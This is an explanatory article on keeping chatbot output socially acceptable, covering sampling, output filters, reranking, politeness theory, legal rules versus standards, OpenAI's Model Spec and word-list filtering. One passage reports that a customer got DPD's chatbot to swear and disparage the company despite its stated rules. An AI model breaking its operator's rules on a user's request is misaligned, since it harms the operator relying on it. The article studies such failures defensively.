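# Keeping language model output socially acceptable: output filters and reranking

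## Where acceptability can be enforced in a language model system

Companies use language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text, in customer-service chats, writing tools, tutoring apps and games. A small part of the output is rude, obscene or otherwise out of place. Output filtering and reranking deal with that part after the model has finished writing. An output filter checks a finished text and either passes it or stops it. Reranking samples several finished texts, scores each with a second model and shows the highest-scoring one. Both methods leave the language model unchanged, so a company can use either with a model it rents from a developer, without access to the model's inner workings.

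The generator is the language model that writes the text. A candidate is a complete reply from the generator that no reader has seen yet. The acceptability standard defines what text a given setting allows, and it may be written down or only implied by a set of labelled examples.

### How a generator writes a reply

A generator works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the reply so far, and converts the scores into probabilities:

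P(token) = exp(s/T) / Z

Here s is the token's score (called a logit), T is a setting called temperature, and Z is the sum of exp(s/T) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the reply. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that at a temperature of 1, this is mathematically the same as drawing a whole reply from the model's distribution over replies.

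The sampling temperature affects how likely a model is to produce a swear word. Suppose only three tokens can follow the words "I am": "sorry" with a score of 2, "afraid" with 1, and "damn" with −2. At a temperature of 1, "damn" has a probability of about 1.3%. This falls to 0.03% at 0.5 and rises to nearly 8% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

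The random draw is the main reason one prompt yields different replies, but removing it does not quite remove the variety. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment that sent a large open model the same request, to tell about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. The replies differed because a server processes many customers' requests in batches, whose size varies with traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and a tiny difference in a sum can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers fixed the order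 of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

This means that one good reply in testing is weak evidence about a chatbot's next one. The chance of an obscenity also grows with the length of the reply. If each token had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of being an obscenity, about 2% of 200-token replies would contain at least one.

Language models produce obscenities because developers train them to predict text that people wrote, and people swear and insult each other. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) started from a chatbot trained on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, and observed that models which imitate human conversation pick up its toxic language. Their models also often copied the user's wording. An angry customer is therefore more likely to get an angry answer, since another swear word is a likely continuation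 of a message full of swearing. Later training on human preferences makes today's assistants far more polite by default, but it doesn't reduce the probability of every unwanted output to zero.

### Three kinds of unacceptable text

Take a parcel company whose customer asks a chatbot, for the third time, where the parcel is. Here are four candidates, invented for illustration:

- A: "As I already told you, read the tracking page."
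- B: "I'm sorry about the wait. Your parcel is on today's van."
- C: "No idea where your bloody parcel is, but I'll check!"
- D: "I'm sorry. Another courier would have been quicker."

Candidate A is impolite because it belittles the customer, though it contains no bad words. Candidate C is mildly obscene, but its tone is friendly. Candidate D is courteous and clean, and its only problem is that the operator, the company that runs the chatbot, would not want it on its website.

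Real conversations mix the three. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery firm DPD who couldn't find his parcel, got the company's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about its own uselessness (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). The swearing was cheerful and came with a promise to be as helpful as possible. In the same exchange, according to TechInformed, the bot called DPD slow and unreliable and its customer service terrible, without using profanity. A profanity check would have caught the swearing but missed the criticism of the company. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI component.

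Text can be unwanted even if it criticises no one. Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its "mother". Drawing on the company's account, Uri Gal traced this to scripts that staff had written years earlier, probably triggered by an entry resembling a birthdate (*Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'*, University of Sydney, 2026). If so, the generator never wrote those lines, and retraining it would not have removed them. A check could have caught them only if it ran after every component that can put words on the screen. Gal also found wrong prices, but those are errors of accuracy, which can appear in a polite reply.

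Software for detecting rude text covers the three kinds unevenly. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) used six categories from Perspective API, a widely used scoring service, in its experiments, including separate ones for insult and profanity. The service's central measure is a toxicity score, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. Under the definition behind this score, which *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) sets out, a text is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of a conversation. That definition does not cover candidate D. Companies differ in what they do not want said in their name, just as what counts as rude depends on the setting.

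Dangerous information is a different problem, although similar systems often handle it. The harm comes from what a reader could do with the content, and polite wording does not reduce it. Anthropic describes safeguards on two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, that block a large share of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, in fields such as virology and toxicology. These safeguards are deliberately broad and apply by subject, so they can block a polite paragraph on virology but not a crude joke about something unrelated.

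### Five points of intervention

The parcel company's reply passes through five places where somebody could have made it more acceptable. They differ in who can reach them.

| Point of intervention | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and fine-tuning | The generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training | The weights, and the original training text for the earliest stage |
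| Prompt | The instructions that precede the customer's message | Text going in |
| Token choice during generation | The probabilities at each step | Token probabilities, or a provider's setting that adjusts them |
| Screening of finished text | Whether the reply appears | Text coming out |
| Selection among candidates | Which of several replies appears | Text coming out, several times per message |

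Developers can first enforce acceptability before training, by removing offensive passages from the training text. Xu and colleagues tried removing individual messages and also dropping every author with more than 12% of posts flagged. They stress that the large first-stage dataset must be cleaned, because a model trained on offensive language at that stage retains it whatever the later data contain. However, a model that has never been trained on insults may respond to one by copying it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic training passages instead of deleting them. In one example, a threat to stab a family became a wish to "intervene harshly", which is milder wording but expresses much the same hostility. Models trained on the rewritten text gave shorter replies on average, and sometimes empty ones.

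Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, costs less. *UniDetox* (2025) used one small model, GPT-2 XL, to help produce a detoxifying text, then fine-tuned three larger models on it. Toxicity fell in all three without separate adjustments for each. The parcel company can fine-tune a rented model only if the developer sells that service.

It can always write a prompt. Before the customer's message the company places instructions such as "be polite, do not swear, do not discuss competitors". How well this works has depended heavily on the generator. The *UniDetox* experiments included a safety instruction of this sort, and it helped a little with one of the three larger models and failed with the other two, all of them models from 2022 and 2023. Diaconescu and colleagues worked with a newer model that developers had trained to follow instructions, and there a prompt with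 guidance and examples came out ahead of six other methods. It reduced the gap between the toxicity profile of the model's replies and that of replies individual users preferred by 47%. Part of that gain came from blander text for everybody, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge suffered. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the company's GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its earlier models, so the trend probably favours prompting. An instruction remains a request, though. DPD's chatbot wrote that its rules forbade swearing and then swore when Beauchamp asked it to. (A chatbot's account of its own rules is not good evidence of what they were, but the swearing happened either way.)

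The third place is inside the sampling loop, where software can lower the scores of chosen tokens before each draw. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to a token's score, with −100 effectively banning the token. If "bloody" were banned, the model would have to word candidate C differently. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can still write an offensive reply entirely from inoffensive words, as in candidate A. In a more elaborate method, a second model adjusts the token probabilities as the text grows, which requires the operator to have access to those probabilities.

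Sampling controls and token probabilities are getting harder to obtain. According to OpenAI's guide, requests to GPT-6 models must leave out temperature and token probabilities whenever reasoning mode is on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mode can't be turned off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature and the related sampling settings. An operator who runs a downloadable model on its own machines keeps full control of the generation loop, but one who rents the strongest models can, for most purposes, only send text and receive text.

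Screening and selection require only the ability to send messages and read the replies. OpenAI's interface offers settings for both in the same request form. One setting scores or blocks the output, and another requests up to 128 replies to one message, though OpenAI charges for every token in all of them. Support varies by model, but an operator can get the same effect with any provider by checking the text itself or sending the message several times. Losing the temperature setting does limit reranking, because the operator can no longer ask for more varied candidates.

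A system can enforce acceptability at more than one point. Welbl and colleagues combined cleaned training data, steering during generation and a filter on finished text. For non-toxic prompts, this cut the measured probability of toxic output to a seventeenth of the best earlier result. For toxic prompts the reduction was sixfold, which fits the observation that rude input makes rude output more likely. Both figures come from automatic scores, which the same researchers found less reliable on text from models that had already been detoxified.

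### One text or several

Screening and selection usually rely on an auxiliary model, which is any second model that scores the generator's text. If the score estimates the probability that the text belongs to some category, such as profanity, the auxiliary model is a classifier. For example, a score of 0.70 for candidate C means an estimated 70% chance that it is profane. A filter blocks text whose score reaches a set threshold, so it would block candidate C at a threshold of 0.5 but show it to the customer at 0.8.

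A reward model is another kind of auxiliary model. Developers train it on people's choices between replies, and it gives each reply a single quality score that is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A score of 2.1 for candidate B and 0.2 for candidate A means only that people would probably prefer B.

These scores only approximate acceptability. Welleck and colleagues represent the user's true standard as a function that normally can't be measured, and treat every practical score as an approximation of it. The approximation can be wrong in both filtering and reranking, but the two methods use it differently.

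A filter asks for a yes or no about one text. In symbols, it shows a reply y if c(y) < t, where c is the classifier's score and t the threshold. A reranker compares several. It draws candidates y₁ to y_N and, in the simplest version, called best-of-N, shows the one with the highest score v(y). Give the parcel company's four candidates some invented scores:

| Candidate | Classifier score (filter stops at 0.5) | Reward model score |
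|---|---|---|
| A, impolite | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| B, acceptable | 0.02 | 2.1 |
| C, obscene | 0.70 | −1.5 |
| D, unwanted by the operator | 0.05 | 0.9 |

If the generator produces A first, the filter passes it because 0.35 is below the threshold. The customer gets a curt answer even though the generator could have produced B, which is much better, because a filter on its own never searches for a better reply. A reranker given all four candidates shows B. If B is not in the sample, it shows D, the reply that advertises the competition, and if every candidate were as bad as C, it would show the least bad of them. A reranker on its own never withholds a reply, because some candidate always has the highest score.

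The type of auxiliary model does not determine whether a system filters or reranks. Diaconescu and colleagues built their reranker on an ordinary toxicity classifier and picked the candidate whose scores were closest to a given user's profile. An operator could also use a reward model as a filter by setting a threshold on its score.

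## Setting the standard, and why fixed rules fall short

The scores in a filter or reranker approximate a standard of acceptability, so an operator has to settle on that standard before choosing a threshold or a reward model. The obvious first step is to list things the generator must never write, such as swear words. A list is enough for some products but fails for others, and linguists and lawyers had explained most of the reasons long before chatbots existed.

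### One sentence in five settings

A generator might write "You've had a shit week" in any of the places below, each listed with the verdict most readers would probably give.

| Setting | Verdict | What decides it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character in a novel says it to her brother | Acceptable | The words belong to a character, and adults will read them | The book is for seven-year-olds |
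| A bank's help desk writes it to a customer who has lost her card | Unacceptable | A company is addressing a stranger | The customer wrote it, and the bank is copying her complaint into a record |
| A user wants a message for a close friend | Acceptable | The two of them talk like this | The message goes to a group chat that includes the friend's new boss |
| A news report quotes a minister saying it to a colleague | Acceptable to many newspapers, though some would mask a letter or two | The minister said it, and her wording is the news | She actually said "a bad week" |
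| A chatbot replies to a user whose father has just died | Disputed | Whether this user would hear warmth or crudeness | The user called it a shit week first |

The sentence contains none of the facts that decide whether it is acceptable. An output filter that receives only the reply y computes a score c(y), which is the same in every row because y is the same string. Whatever the threshold, the filter will either block the novelist's dialogue or let the bank swear at its customer. A better classifier would have the same problem unless it also received the context k and computed c(y, k).

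Parts of k are easy to supply. The bank knows that it is a bank. The conversation shows whether the bereaved user swore first, and software can pass the conversation along with the reply. But nobody has told the system who reads the group chat. As OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out, a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and it rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to the text afterwards. (The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave.)

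### Face, distance and power

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987) gives the best-known explanation of why words that suit one listener offend another. It starts from face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep up. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Much ordinary talk threatens one or the other. Criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face.

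How much care a speaker takes depends, in their account, on a sum:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D the social distance between speaker and listener, P the power the listener has over the speaker, and R the size of the imposition as their culture sees it. On an invented scale from 1 to 5, asking a flatmate for the salt might score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Asking the same flatmate to lend a month's rent would score 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, and asking a new employer for the same loan would score 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. As W rises, speakers move from bluntness to friendliness, then to deference and apology, then to hints, and finally to silence.

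In these terms, the parcel company's candidate A, "As I already told you, read the tracking page", is rude because it implies that the customer wasn't paying attention, which attacks his positive face. The theory also deals fairly well with the bank and the two friends. Close friends have a small D, and Brown and Levinson list in-group slang as a way of showing friendliness, so the swear word can be polite between friends. The bank's customer is a stranger who can take her money elsewhere, and the bank would be assuming a closeness she hasn't agreed to if it used the same word.

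The bereaved user is a harder case because the values in the sum are those that speaker and listener assume, and take each other to assume, and people don't share an assumption about chatbots. Some treat a chatbot as a search box and others as a confidant, so D could be almost anything. The sum is of little use for the novel and the news report, where the reader is not the person addressed.

Brown and Levinson claimed that the underlying wants are universal while each culture sets its own values. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on language models. They built PLUM, a collection of 500 prompts each in English, Hindi and Spanish, divided equally among two polite styles, two impolite ones and a blunt one. A language model drafted the prompts and fluent speakers revised them. The researchers sent each of the 1,500 prompts to five models three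 times, after a neutral, a polite and an impolite conversation, which produced 22,500 replies. They scored the replies on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and toxicity.

Polite prompts improved average reply quality by up to 11%, but no single style worked best in every language. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. Of the models tested, Llama 3 was the most sensitive to tone. The study measured how the user's tone affected the quality of replies, not whether readers found them polite, so it is only indirect evidence about acceptability. Still, an operator probably could not write one rule about tone in English, translate it, and get the same effect in Hindi and Spanish.

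Mehta and colleagues review two earlier projects that offer more direct evidence. Zhao and Hawkins compared models with people and found that models rely on hedging and indirectness even where human speakers prefer warmth. POLLy, an early system that produced polite sentences for language learners, generated indirect phrasings that people in some cultural settings took as rude. An instruction such as "when in doubt, be less direct" can therefore make a reply worse.

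### Norms that nobody has written down

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) attempts a general account of appropriateness, which includes politeness. It calls a behaviour normative when a community habitually encourages it, or discourages its opposite, through signs of approval and disapproval. Explicit norms, from proverbs to laws, can be stated as rules. Implicit norms have no agreed wording, but members of the community recognise when someone keeps or breaks them, as with how close to stand to someone in conversation.

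Most norms about tone are implicit. An experienced help-desk worker can tell at a glance that candidate A is too sharp, but might struggle to write a test for sharpness that a new colleague could apply. Leibo and colleagues list other properties of appropriateness that make rules hard to write. It is automatic, so people follow norms without being able to say what they are. It is often arbitrary, so nobody can deduce from a principle why one word for excrement suits a doctor's surgery and another doesn't. It also changes, so a written list goes out of date.

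They also distinguish strangers from friends and family. Norms govern how strangers treat each other, and no individual can change them alone. Between friends, shared history matters, as when two people take turns paying for dinner. This suggests that a generator with no knowledge of such history could sensibly write as one would to a stranger until the user gives it reason to do otherwise. The chatbot would then not open its condolences with "a shit week".

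Leibo and colleagues theorize that people decide how to act largely by continuing a situation as precedent suggests, much as a language model continues a text. If that is roughly right, a model trained on a large body of human writing has already absorbed many implicit norms, and an operator can call on them by describing a role instead of listing prohibitions. Leibo and colleagues expect such a model to fail typically by losing track of its role. They defend their account of human decision-making as useful, without claiming that it describes how people really are, so it only loosely supports the case for describing roles. Still, it is consistent with how easily current models adopt a tone from a one-line description.

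An operator can use labelled examples to convey a norm that hasn't been put into words. Annotators mark several thousand replies as acceptable or not, and developers train a classifier to reproduce those labels. This works to the extent that people agree about the cases, and they often disagree about offensive language.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues examined who disagrees about toxicity, and why. In one study 641 people rated the same 15 posts, and in another 173 people rated about 600. The posts included anti-Black remarks, text in African American English, and vulgar language. Annotators who were more conservative or scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate the posts in African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on such ratings learns the views of the people who gave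 them.

The PRISM project (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) found similar variety in what people want from chatbots. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Which models ranked highest depended on which participants scored them.

Averaging does not remove the problem. If six of ten annotators accept a reply, the majority label is "acceptable", but replacing two of those six with stricter annotators makes the same reply "unacceptable". The choice of annotators therefore determines the standard, and an operator that simply hires the cheapest ones sets a standard without realizing it.

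### Rules and standards in law

Courts have long had to apply general words to unforeseen cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, and a dictionary won't settle it. Hart called this uncertainty in general words open texture. It arises because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee.

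A university library might forbid its chatbot to use profanity. A student then asks whether the library has *On Bullshit*, a book by the respected philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking of insults, not titles. The library can add an exception for titles, but then one student asks about a line in a poem, and another asks what a word in a soldier's letter means. Hart did not think such cases made rules a sham. Most cases are clear, and the rule applies to them without any interpretation.

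Legal writers contrast rules with standards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a judge gives a standard its content afterwards, by deciding what was excessive. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they save work overall in situations that come up often. If a rule takes F more hours to write than a standard and saves s hours per case, it saves time overall once the number of cases exceeds F/s. Suppose a detailed rule on swearing takes 40 extra hours to write and saves a human reviewer two minutes per reply. The reviewer's savings make up for the extra writing time after 1,200 replies, which is not many for a busy chatbot.

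Kaplow, however, was writing about human judges. A language model can judge a reply against a written policy for a tiny fraction of what a human reviewer costs, so s falls and the break-even point rises. This removes much of the economic argument for rules but does not affect the argument from predictability.

Kaplow also pointed out that people tend to compare simple rules with complex standards and blame rules for being crude. But rules can be complex too. "No swearing, except in quotations, in titles, in fiction for adults, and in replies to users who swore first" is still a rule, and it gives the right result for most cases in the table. It also allows the bank to swear at any customer who swears first, until the operator thinks of that case and adds an exception.

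American obscenity law mixes the two forms. In *Miller v. California* (1973), which concerned a man who had mailed unrequested brochures for sexually explicit books, the Supreme Court set three conditions for calling a work obscene. An average person applying the community's current standards must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The work must show sexual conduct specifically defined by state law in a patently offensive way. And the work as a whole must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

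The test covers sexual material, not swearing as such. Two years earlier, in *Cohen v. California*, the Court had overturned the conviction of a man whose jacket bore a four-letter word about the military draft. Operators can still learn from how the test is built. Part of it is a rule, because the state has to list the relevant conduct in advance, but the jury decides what is offensive. The jury must also consider the whole work, which a filter checking one sentence at a time cannot do.

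Most usefully, the obscenity test in Miller v. California specifies whose standards count. The Court refused to impose one national standard, reasoning that people in Maine or Mississippi need not tolerate what people in Las Vegas or New York accept. No local jury judges a chatbot's output, and its users may live in all of those places and in Delhi. If the operator doesn't say whose standards apply, the annotators' standards will apply by default.

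### The case for fixed rules

Even though fixed rules fall short, an operator has good reasons not to replace them with a capable model's judgment.

People can plan around a rule. A customer who knows that the bank's chatbot never swears will recognise "You've had a shit week" as a fault and report it. OpenAI makes the same argument for publishing its Model Spec, since a clear public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. It adds that explicit guidance reduces variation between similar prompts by replacing many separate judgement calls with one. OpenAI also argues that a goal like "be helpful and safe" is not enough for even a very intelligent model to work out the right behaviour. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it does not determine which trade-off to make where values conflict. With only a broad goal,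 the model makes those decisions itself and the public has nothing specific to argue about.

A rule also applies the same standard to everyone. Judgement depends on k, which usually includes a guess about the person. If a generator relaxes its language for users who write informally, two customers with the same missing card get different treatment because one of them writes in slang, which may track age, class or dialect. A rule that doesn't depend on the customer avoids this, though even a uniform word list blocks some groups' ordinary speech more often than others'.

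Fixed rules are easier to check as well. An auditor can search a million chatbot replies for any of 200 banned words, and a second auditor who runs the same search will get the same number. Checking whether the replies were courteous requires a person or a model to read them, and two readers will return different totals. A rule also stays the same when the provider replaces the chatbot's model, whereas a model's judgments about what is appropriate may change with every release.

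A flat ban on profanity is right for a product like the parcel company's chatbot. Simple rules block some acceptable text, but this one blocks very little, since hardly any customer needs the chatbot to swear. The company fixed the setting when it decided what the chatbot was for, so k barely varies, and a score that ignores k works almost as well as one that includes it.

Rules also fall short when one generator serves many settings at once, and when unacceptable text has no telltale words, as in candidate A.

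### Profanity in OpenAI's Model Spec

The same OpenAI model may draft a thriller, answer questions for a bank and chat with someone late at night. To handle this range, the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override root or system rules, which mostly concern serious harm. Next come instructions from developers, the businesses that build on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines are at the bottom, and context can override them even if the user doesn't ask.

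OpenAI classed avoiding profanity as a guideline. In its example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing. The company said it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. In its March 2026 essay, it added that a user who asks for a roast, a string of comic insults, should generally get one despite the default against abuse.

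These levels settle several rows of the table. A novelist who asks for harsh dialogue overrides the guideline, as the pirate fan does. The bank can turn the weak default into a firm rule for its product by writing "never swear" into its instructions. Because developers outrank users, a customer who then asks for profanity should not get it. The levels help least with the bereaved user, who has asked for no particular style, so the model has to infer from a few messages how she would react to the word.

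In August 2026, TechRadar editor Graham Barlow reported in *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* that ChatGPT had used the f-word to describe how awful a character's actions were during a conversation about the animated series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. He had written "God damn" but nothing stronger. He said colleagues had noticed the same thing, and a quick search turned up two Reddit threads about it. He pointed to the Model Spec, which OpenAI had updated that week, and suggested that ChatGPT had matched his tone and so overridden the guideline.

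The guideline may have permitted the swearing, but it doesn't explain well why the swearing began then, because OpenAI (2025) had already published the same guideline, with the same pirate, eighteen months earlier in the version of February 12, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes in the August 18 update as conduct with teenagers, false premises in questions, outdated guidance for older models, a new section on capabilities and limits, and small changes and copy edits, with no mention of profanity.

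The Russian technology site Hi-News.ru raised another possible cause. Its article *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) noted that the complaints coincided with the move of free users to a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. A change of model is a more plausible cause than a sentence that had been in place for a year and a half. Barlow wrote that he did not know whether the swearing was deliberate or a side effect of making the model more conversational. The cause remains unconfirmed, and the reports are anecdotes, with no figures for how often ChatGPT swore before or after.

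The episode shows a weakness of implicit overrides. Readers could argue either way about whether "God damn" in a chat about a violent cartoon invited the f-word, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the model broke its default or followed it correctly. Barlow liked the result but assumed that others would not. He also wrote that it broke his mental model of how ChatGPT talks, which is roughly what happens when a speaker wrongly assumes a small D.

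Newer models may be swearing more. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* reported in November 2026 on a study by the testing firm Vals. The study's author, Connor Frank, said that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". A curse in working notes threatens nobody's face if no customer reads it, so an operator needs to apply its standard to such notes only if the product displays them.

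OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company dropped most of its style rules and kept most of the remaining ones as defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Style should now adapt to what people prefer, and a new default is to follow relevant social norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override.

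Swearing is a matter of style and social norms, so the new text probably leaves it to context even more than the old one did. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, OpenAI has replaced some explicit norms with an instruction to follow the implicit ones.

OpenAI has also added guidance on reading context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists several of the new principles. The model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference, so a user who asked for a pirate voice on Monday should not get one on Tuesday. A preference that the model has inferred must never outweigh an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority, such as the bank's. What suits a private reply may also be out of place in an email or a document. In OpenAI's example, a draft to a user's colleagues must not reveal her pregnancy. The same caution would keep casual language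 from a private chat out of a status report. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### A written policy applied by judgement

Between a bare list and unaided judgement lies a written policy with worked examples, which a person or a model then applies case by case. OpenAI compares it to a constitution with case law: the text states principles and some firm rules, and decided cases show how to apply them where the text runs out. For the parcel company, such a policy might read:

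- Purpose: customers should find out where their parcel is and feel that the company takes them seriously.
- Always: no swearing in the company's own voice, and no recommending other couriers.
- Normally: apologise once for a delay, then give the facts.
- Acceptable: a customer asks for a copy of his complaint, which contains a swear word, and the reply reproduces it in full.
- Unacceptable: "As I already told you, read the tracking page." It blames the customer for asking.

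The company can enforce the firm lines with a word list, which triggers the filter when a reply contains any word on it. It can leave the rest to a guard model, a language model that reads the policy and classifies each reply against it. The policy's examples give the guard model much of the guidance it needs. The complaint example shows that the ban on swearing applies to the company's own voice, and the tracking page example includes a reason that also applies to other wordings.

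*Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far of how consistently anyone can apply a document like this. The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real use, and generated more than 300,000 queries that each set two values against one another. One query is about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, which pits social equity against business effectiveness. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and an automated judge scored how far each answer favoured a given value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, which ranges from 0, when all the scores are the same, to 3, when six are 0 and six are 6.

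At least two models behaved in meaningfully different ways on more than 220,000 of the queries, and on more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. To test whether the wording of the rules partly explained this, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five violated it on the same query 5 to 13 times as often when the query was a high-disagreement one. Many of these queries involved passages that contradict each other or can be read in several ways, and the researchers counted thousands of such cases. For instance, the principle of assuming good intentions repeatedly conflicted with restrictions on risky information.

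The three judges, models from different developers, also disagreed about whether replies complied with the Spec. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 would mean that they agreed in 71% of cases. In one dispute, two judges could each cite a passage of the Spec for opposite verdicts on a reply that pushed back on a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the reply because the Spec allows a model to act like a conscientious employee, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because the user had only asked for changes to a text.

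The researchers built every query to force a conflict, so these figures describe hard cases, not ordinary use. The values came from Claude, and Claude models did most of the judging. Zhang and colleagues caution that differences in training data and methods contribute to the disagreement, along with gaps in the text. *SpecEval* (2025) gives some idea of performance outside deliberately built conflicts. It tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from published specifications, with language models as judges, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. In one case, GPT-4.1 broke a requirement of rational optimism by making guarantees it could not keep.

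Neither study tested a short policy for a single product. A parcel company's page of guidance has far fewer principles that could conflict than OpenAI's Spec, so judges should agree on it more often, though that would need testing.

How the judge's question is worded probably matters too. When the annotators for PLUM sorted prompts into five types of politeness and impoliteness, their kappa averaged 0.83, about twice that of the three models judging compliance. The tasks and judges differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that judges agree more easily on what a sentence does than on whether it is permissible. "Does the reply blame the customer?" is likely to get more consistent answers than "Is the reply appropriate?" The operator then has to decide in advance which answers make a reply unacceptable.

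Examples help only if they lie near the line between acceptable and unacceptable replies. OpenAI describes its examples as short exchanges, often about a hard request, that pair a compliant reply with a non-compliant one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October have answers nobody would dispute, so they don't teach what to do in difficult cases. For the parcel company, a reply that calls the customer an idiot would be a wasted example. In a more useful one, a customer writes "what a shit week, and now this", and the reply is "That does sound like a rotten week. Your parcel is on today's van." Staff may well disagree about whether "rotten" is acceptable, and their decision gives a guard model guidance on how much warmth the company wants.

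An operator can look for such cases with a small version of the stress test. Several people, or several models, separately apply the draft policy to a few hundred stored replies. The replies they disagree on show where the policy is unclear. Someone with authority then rules on each of these and adds the best examples to the policy, each with a sentence explaining the ruling. A majority vote would bring back the problem of the ten annotators, so the policy should name who decides and whose reactions they are trying to predict. For a parcel company, those are its customers' reactions.

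As in common law, each new ruling has to be reconciled with the earlier ones, and a policy with 500 examples will contain contradictions. A long policy also takes more compute, because a guard model with the policy in its prompt processes all of it for every reply. Replacing an old example is therefore better than adding a new one beside it.

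## Screening finished text with word lists and classifiers

Once an operator has a policy, a program has to apply it to each reply before the customer sees the reply. A word list is the simplest way to do this, and it makes predictable mistakes. A classifier can catch rudeness that has no telltale words, but it returns a probability, so the operator has to choose a cutoff.

### Matching words

A language model can write the same word in several forms. A chatbot might start a sentence with "Bloody", put asterisks around the word for emphasis, or copy "blooooody" from an angry customer. Filters therefore normalise the text before looking up any words. They typically change capitals to lower case, replace unusual characters with plain ones, remove formatting marks, and shorten any run of three or more identical letters to two.

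Normalising can also create swear words that the generator never wrote. Removing apostrophes turns "He'll be with you by noon" into a sentence that begins with "hell". Removing accents turns the Spanish "años" (years) into "anos" (anuses), so a filter could stop a chatbot from telling customers how many years the company has been in business. Steps that work for English need checking again for every other language.

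The software then compares the result with the list, either word by word or as a string of characters. Whole-word matching blocks "shit" but passes "shitty" unless that is listed too. It also requires finding where words begin and end, which is harder in Chinese because writers put no spaces between words. Substring matching blocks any text that contains the listed letters in sequence, so one entry covers every compound but also blocks many innocent words.

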